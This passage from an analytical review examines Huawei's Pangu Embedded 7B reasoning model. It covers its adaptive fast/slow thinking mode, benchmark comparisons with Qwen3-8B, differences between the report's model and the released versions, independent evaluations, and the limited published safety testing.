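After three rounds of imitation, the model scored 57.3 on AIME, and the finished model scores 81.9 in slow mode. Its score also rises from 44.5 to 67.1 on LiveCodeBench and from 53.5 to 68.0 on GPQA. These are by far the largest gains in the report, and no experiment separates their causes.

The most likely causes of the gains are reinforcement learning and the earlier training on long worked solutions. Learning to switch modes is an unlikely cause, since the slow specialist scores 81.8 on AIME without it. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from trial runs on an early checkpoint. In one, training on about 30,000 mathematics questions produced curves that rose steadily. In another, 300 steps on contest programming problems added 6 points on LiveCodeBench, about a quarter of the eventual gain.

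The final run was separate and used the full reward system, so it may well have achieved more. But the team never tested the model without MARS, the skipping rule or the 1:7:2 mix. These parts are plausible, and they work together in the finished model, but a developer with a limited budget could not tell from the report which ones to copy.

In a side experiment, further fine-tuning on a mixture that included legal and business material raised the average score on LawBench, a set of 20 legal tasks, from 49.97% to 54.59%. Scores improved on 17 of the tasks.

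### Letting the model choose

The adaptive mode needs no switch. To train it, the team had language models rate mathematics questions from 1 to 5 on the amount of computation and on the number of reasoning steps required. Questions rated 2 or lower on both scales counted as easy, and the rest as hard. The team paired easy questions with short, correct answers. For the hard ones, a slow-thinking model wrote long solutions with the reasoning inside a marked block.

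The team then fine-tuned the slow-thinking model on about 300,000 examples of each kind. The model learned to open a reasoning block for questions that resembled the hard ones and to leave it out for the others. It was only imitating how other models had sorted the questions, so nothing in this step rewarded a good choice or penalized wasted tokens. Users can override its choice in ordinary language, for instance by asking for a simpler answer.

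| Test | Accuracy without adaptive mode | Accuracy with it | Average tokens without it | Average tokens with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.98% | 95.39% | 2,721 | 325 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 92.2% | 3,066 | 2,725 |

On GSM8K, the model used slow mode for only 14.56% of the problems. It used 88% fewer tokens and got about eight more of the 1,319 problems wrong. On MATH-500, it used 11% fewer tokens and got one more problem wrong. It also used slow mode more often on problems with higher official difficulty levels.

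Part of the reduction in tokens on GSM8K comes from how wasteful Pangu Embedded was without the adaptive mode. It used nearly as many tokens on grade-school arithmetic as on competition mathematics. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 978 tokens per GSM8K problem for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, though that model was much less accurate than Pangu Embedded.

The averages also exclude the longest 5% of outputs. Since only 14.56% of the adaptive model's GSM8K answers were slow, this probably removes about a third of the slow answers. If the excluded answers averaged 3,000 tokens, the true mean would be about 459 tokens instead of 325. The reduction would still exceed 80%, so the conclusion holds.

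More seriously, the team did not report how the fast mode alone does on these two tests. If it also scored about 95% on GSM8K, choosing between modes would add little there, and always answering quickly would use even less compute.

Huawei tested the adaptive mode only on mathematics. Luo and colleagues tested the released 7B model on code, where its automatic mode solved 92.7% of the HumanEval exercises, compared with 85.4% in fast mode and 95.1% in slow mode. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, automatic mode scored 80.2%, about three points higher than both other modes. So the automatic setting is usable outside mathematics, at least in the later release, but these scores don't show how often it used slow thinking or whether it used the right mode for each problem.

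### Is this metacognition?

The full title of Huawei's report calls the model a "dual-system LLM reasoner with metacognition", but the report never defines metacognition. In psychology, the term means keeping track of one's own thinking and using that information to decide what to do next. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, call these two parts monitoring and control, and note that language-model research often uses the term loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking, for each finding, what the model monitors, how we know, and whether the result guides its next steps.

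Pangu Embedded clearly has a form of control, since it decides whether to reason. The evidence for monitoring is weak. Its training labels are based on other models' ratings of the question, and don't show whether Pangu Embedded itself would answer correctly. It uses slow thinking more often at MATH-500's higher difficulty levels, but a model could do that just by recognising hard-looking questions. The repetition repair does involve monitoring, but by a separate program.

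A better test would use questions that outside raters consider equally hard but that Pangu Embedded solves at different rates. If the model chose slow mode more often for questions it tends to get wrong, that would be evidence of self-monitoring. The team already had a measure of the model's own success rate, the difficulty score C from the imitation stage, but did not use it to teach the adaptive mode. "Automatic difficulty sorting" would describe the published results better than "metacognition".

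### Learning the choice from results

Other researchers have trained models to choose according to their own results. In AdaptThink, which came out in the same month as Huawei's report, each training answer gets this advantage:

A = δ × (1 if the answer skips reasoning, otherwise 0) + R − R̄

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R̄ is the original model's average on that question. With the bonus δ, skipping the reasoning is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than δ. A reasoning model almost never skips at first, so Zhang and colleagues forced it to skip in half the training answers. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 51% fewer tokens on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose by 4.1 points, and 64% fewer on MATH-500, where it rose by 1.4 points. The model had more room to improve than Pangu Embedded because it started from much lower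 accuracy. But its choices depended on whether it could solve the problem without reasoning, which is closer to what "metacognition" implies.

*Thinkless* (2025) trains the choice of mode separately from the accuracy of the answer, so that neither goal dominates training. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, let a small model choose between almost no reasoning, a little or a lot. Its brief answers were more accurate than its long ones, which suggests it was using the brief modes for easier problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons at all, and report using about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods. A developer could now train a model to choose its mode based on its own results with much less compute than when Huawei built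 its 600,000 examples.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) finds that models produce useful signals about whether their answers are right but don't use them to steer their reasoning. Adding a control program that used these signals to decide when to stop or retry improved the results without changing the model.

Detecting a wrong answer is also different from predicting whether more reasoning will fix it. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) stopped models partway through GSM8K and MATH-500 problems and compared answering at once with reasoning for another 256 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the extra reasoning corrected 26.6% of wrong answers and made 1.4% of right answers wrong. The simple controllers they tested mostly detected errors and were little better at predicting which ones more reasoning would correct. Pangu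 Embedded's adaptive mode chooses between fast and slow thinking at the start of the response, before there is an answer to check.

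## Do Pangu Embedded's published results hold up?

Huawei's main claim is that Pangu Embedded beats other models of about the same size, especially Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that also has fast and slow modes. Huawei's own comparison supports this, with one exception in fast mode. The evidence is weaker for the models Huawei later released, and outside tests support the claim even less.

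### The comparison with Qwen3-8B

| Test | Pangu, slow | Qwen3-8B, slow | Pangu, fast | Qwen3-8B, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.0 | 62.0 (Alibaba's figure) | 58.0 | 39.3 (Alibaba's figure) |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.1 | 61.8 | 27.2 | 24.5 |
| ArenaHard | 93.9 | 89.9 | 77.0 | 79.6 (Alibaba's figure) |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.0 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 62.2 |

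*Pangu Embedded* marks three of the Qwen3-8B scores as coming from Alibaba and presents the rest as Huawei's own measurements. The fast-mode AIME score of 29.1 is unmarked but identical to Alibaba's figure, so Huawei may have copied it too.

Where Huawei ran Qwen3-8B itself, it did not understate the model's scores. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the model 76.0 on AIME 2024 and 85.8 on ArenaHard in slow mode, 3.4 and 4.1 points below Huawei's measurements. Using Alibaba's figures would have widened Pangu's leads to 5.9 and 8.1 points.

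The 2.5-point AIME lead is less than a single problem is worth, and it is still too small to be good evidence that one model is better. Even with 17 passes per model, chance variation between runs would give the difference a standard error of up to 2.5 points, as large as the lead. A different set of 30 problems could easily reverse the models' order.

The 6.5-point lead on MMLU-Pro is the most reliable, because the test is large and has fixed answers, and Huawei ran both models. The GPQA lead is nearly as big, about 12 of the 198 questions, but Huawei measured one model and Alibaba measured the other. The 19-point gap in fast mode has the same limitation.

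Always choosing the most likely next word made Pangu Embedded repeat itself, so Huawei also dropped words that scored too far below the best one and chose from the rest. The team doesn't say whether it used the same method for the rival models. Most of the tests began with worked examples, which may also suit some models better than others.

Pangu Embedded beat the other two models in the comparison, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, on all five tests in both modes. It also scored 50.0% on the LawBench legal tasks before any legal training, against 46.9% for Qwen3-8B. The team concedes that different training data may explain part of that gap.

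### The missing MATH-500 score

Huawei names MATH-500 as one of its tests but leaves it out of the main comparison. The highest score it reports on the test is 92.4%, which the model got without adaptive mode in an experiment on that mode. Yang and colleagues report 97.4% for Qwen3-8B and 97.0% for Qwen3-4B, a model about half the size.

A five-point gap on this test is 25 problems. On these figures, Pangu Embedded scored lower than the model Huawei left out of its five-row table, though the two teams used different settings, which could account for some of the gap. Huawei gives no reason for the omission.

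### Is the released model the one in the report?

Outsiders can't download the exact model that Huawei describes in its report, as far as the evidence shows. They can download three later ones:

| Test | Report's model | openPangu-Embedded-7B | V1.1 | openPangu-R-7B-2512 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 71.57 | 79.02 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.0 | 70.54 | 73.74 | 75.4 | 62.0 |
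| LiveCodeBench | 67.1 | 54.04 | 58.27 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| ArenaHard | 93.9 | 85.80 | – | – | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.0 | 76.32 | 72.81 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 95.00 | 96.00 | – | 97.4 |

The scores for the first release come from its openPangu model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights. The release trails Qwen3-8B on three of the five headline tests and also on MATH-500. Its scores are lower than those in the report by about three problems on AIME, averaged over 16 runs, and by 13 points on LiveCodeBench problems from the same months. Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences that large.

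Test settings could explain some of the gap between the release's scores and those of the report's model. Huawei tested the release with an empty system prompt, the instruction that normally precedes a conversation, and added no prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. The release isn't simply a weaker copy, though, because it scores higher than the report's model on GPQA and MATH-500.

The way users switch modes suggests more strongly that the first release is a different version from the report's model. The report's model follows an instruction at the start of the prompt and, if there is none, automatically adjusts how long it thinks. The first release uses slow thinking by default and switches to fast mode when the user adds a tag to the end of a message. Huawei had to train this behaviour into the model, so it probably redid at least the last stage of training.

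V1.1 restored the automatic choice. *FreedomIntelligence/openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1* (2025), a summary by the hosting company Featherless, puts V1.1's general training at about 25 trillion tokens, up from 19 trillion for the first release. V1.1 scored more than seven points higher than the first release on AIME but 3.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro, which leaves it roughly level with Qwen3-8B on both tests. Featherless gives no test settings, so the LiveCodeBench score may cover different problems.

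The third model's higher AIME score can't confirm the report's results, because openPangu-R-7B-2512 is a new model. According to its model card, it has 27 layers instead of 34, a different attention mechanism and 30 trillion tokens of training. Its LiveCodeBench score also covers later problems, from January to May 2025. Huawei says it always took the model's most likely next token in these tests. Repeated runs should then come out nearly the same, so it is unclear what averaging 16 AIME runs adds.

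Huawei's later 7B model, openPangu-R-7B-2512, scores higher than the older Qwen3-8B in competition mathematics but lower on two tests that its model card includes and the 2025 comparison left out. On LiveBench, a broad mix of tasks, it scores 58.1 in slow mode, while Yang and colleagues report 67.1 for Qwen3-8B. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit, it scores 72.8 in slow mode and 78.0 in fast mode, against 85.0 for Qwen3-8B.

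### What outside tests found

The most direct outside comparison comes from seven researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, ran V1.1 in automatic mode and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode:

| Test | V1.1 | Qwen3-8B | V1.1's lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.67% | 80.00% | 2 of 30 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.77% | 75.76% | 2 of 198 |
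| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with stricter checks) | 90.24% | 88.41% | 3 of 164 |
| GSM8K | 94.54% | 97.19% | −35 of 1,319 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.02% | 96.33% | −74 of 1,172 |

Li and colleagues call the AIME lead substantial and describe V1.1 as a specialist in hard problems. The counts don't support much of this, because each of V1.1's three leads is only two or three questions and its two deficits are much larger. Some of the deficit may come from automatic mode, in which the model can answer easy-looking questions without reasoning.

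This study changes the comparison between the two models most on GPQA. Huawei's six-point lead relied on Alibaba's score of 62.0 for Qwen3-8B. When the Harbin group ran both models under one procedure, Qwen3-8B scored nearly 14 points higher than that, and the lead shrank to one point. The group tested V1.1 rather than the model in Huawei's report, but Huawei lists V1.1 as better on GPQA, so much of the original lead probably came from the mismatch in testing.

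The group also tested DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It tied with Qwen3-8B on AIME and scored 67.68% on GPQA. Like Qwen3-8B, it scored lower than V1.1 on the first three tests in the table and higher on the other two.

Li and colleagues also ran V1.1 in fast mode alone, which fills a gap in Huawei's evidence for the adaptive mode. Fast mode scored 93.56% on GSM8K, only 13 problems, or about one percentage point, below automatic mode. On AIME, fast mode solved eight fewer of the 30 problems, so thinking longer helps more on hard problems.

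A separate experiment had the model criticise and revise its own answers. In fast mode, this raised V1.1's score from 61.7% to 67.8% on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, and from 84.2% to 89.0% on HumanEval. In automatic mode, revision lowered its HumanEval score from 95.7% to 91.5%, perhaps because the model had already checked its work while reasoning. In the Pangu-Agent experiments, a review step never worked better than giving the model a few worked examples, but those experiments used weaker models and most of their tasks took many steps.

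### How the setup changes the score

Other outside results show how easily a test can go wrong. In *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of storing the 7B model's parameters with fewer bits. Before compression, the model scored only 40.9% on HumanEval and 44.8% on MATH-500. Luo and colleagues had measured 85.4% on HumanEval, even in fast mode.

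The test software is a more likely explanation than the model. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, the full model scored 36.5% and a copy compressed to 3 bits per parameter scored 68.8%. The compression lowered nearly all the other scores, so it can't have nearly doubled the model's ability to interpret pronouns. Shi and colleagues used standard software with mostly default scoring, and they don't name the release or the thinking mode in their description of the settings. Their figures are therefore poor evidence of how capable the model is.

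The system prompt also matters a great deal. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how chatbots adapt to different kinds of English, tested V1.1 in fast mode. With no system prompt, 76% of replies ran on until they hit the length limit, so a tester who left the prompt out could easily conclude that the model was broken. With Huawei's Chinese prompt, 45% of replies were mostly in Chinese. An English translation of the same prompt removed the Chinese replies.

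The compression studies give more useful evidence about whether the model is practical to run. Both found that the 7B model loses little or no accuracy with 8-bit storage. Shi and colleagues found 4-bit storage usable, but most 2-bit versions did no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues cut memory use from 16.8 to 10.6 gigabytes when processing two prompts at once. That helps Huawei's case for small machines, but both groups tested the model on Ascend accelerators, not on phones or other small devices. Luo and colleagues also tested an automatic mode that the first release's model card doesn't mention, so they may have been using V1.1.

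The Harbin, Tianjin and Beihang studies list only university affiliations, so they come from outside Huawei, though the company could still have supported them. Only the Harbin study compares the model with current rivals, so the independent evidence on Huawei's main claim comes from one group testing one later version of the model.

### Pangu as a search agent

Huawei also trained a 7B Pangu reasoning model to search the web. Its DeepDiver project reported in 2025 that this model matched DeepSeek-R1 on web questions. Part of the evidence came from WebPuzzle, the team's own set of 275 test questions. On a test that size, a score near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so either model could be modestly better than the other. The test may also suit the team's training better than a rival's.

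The downloadable openPangu-Embedded-7B-DeepDiver is a fuller agent. It can search, open web pages, handle files and write long reports, and it divides the work among several agents. Featherless' *openpangu/openPangu-Embedded-7B-DeepDiver* (2026) lists 8.3% on the English version of BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, 18.3% on the Chinese version, and 39.0% on XBench-DeepSearch, another search test. These tests use different questions from WebPuzzle's, so the low scores don't refute the earlier claim, but they do show that the agent is far from a dependable researcher.

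The model's name suggests that Huawei built DeepDiver on openPangu-Embedded-7B, but Featherless doesn't identify the starting version. Treating DeepDiver as a related model is safer than treating it as a test of Pangu Embedded.

In Huawei's results for openPangu-R-7B-2512, long reasoning seems to help much less with tool use than with competition mathematics. Slow mode beats fast mode by 21 points on AIME 2024, but by only about two points on average across the three parts of Tau2-Bench, where an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers. On the airline part, slow mode does slightly worse. Pangu-Agent's best Llama agent also did not use written reasoning.

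### The unnamed teacher and the origin dispute

Huawei never names the teacher model whose answers Pangu Embedded learned from. For the legal experiment, it says only that "more advanced" language models wrote many of the solutions. By contrast, Yang and colleagues report that the small Qwen3 models learned from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The teacher matters because it can account for much of a small model's ability. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of improving the same 8B checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU hours, while further distillation, in which the teacher corrected the student's own attempts, raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours. Huawei used a different kind of distillation, in which the student imitates finished answers. But without knowing the teacher, outsiders can't tell how much of Pangu Embedded's skill came from it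 rather than from Huawei's methods.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Pangu Pro MoE, a larger Huawei model, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Noah's Ark Lab denied it. The dispute was about reusing another model's parameters, which is different from learning from its answers. Because the allegation concerned Pangu Pro MoE, it is not evidence against the 7B Pangu Embedded.

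Huawei says it trained openPangu-Embedded-7B from scratch on Ascend chips. If so, the model did not start from anyone else's parameters, though its teacher model could still have come from another company. The release uses the same no-thinking tag as Qwen3, but any developer can adopt a tag, so the match doesn't show where the parameters came from. Outsiders can test that by comparing the open weights with those of other models.

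### Safety

Huawei has published little evidence about Pangu Embedded's safety. The team mentions safety once in defining its reward, alongside coherence, as an example of the human preferences that training should encourage. None of the report's experiments tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to persuade it to comply.

The first release's model card has no such test either. Its sample code includes a system prompt that tells the model to obey the law and to refuse requests involving violence, pornography, terrorism or discrimination. Anyone who runs the weights can delete that prompt. Huawei ran its published benchmarks with the system prompt empty, so the scores don't show how the model behaves with the safety instructions or whether the instructions make it less capable. In the disclaimer, Huawei declines to guarantee that the model is accurate, secure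 or safe.

The card for openPangu-R-7B-2512 comes a little closer to a safety test, reporting whether the model's summaries stick to the source text. The model scored 96.4% in slow mode and 96.8% in fast mode. This is evidence of reliability, but a model that summarises faithfully can still help with something harmful. The Harbin, Tianjin and Beihang groups measured ability and the effects of compression, not refusals. A company offering one of these models to the public would need to run its own safety tests, and repeat them after compressing the model or changing its system prompt.
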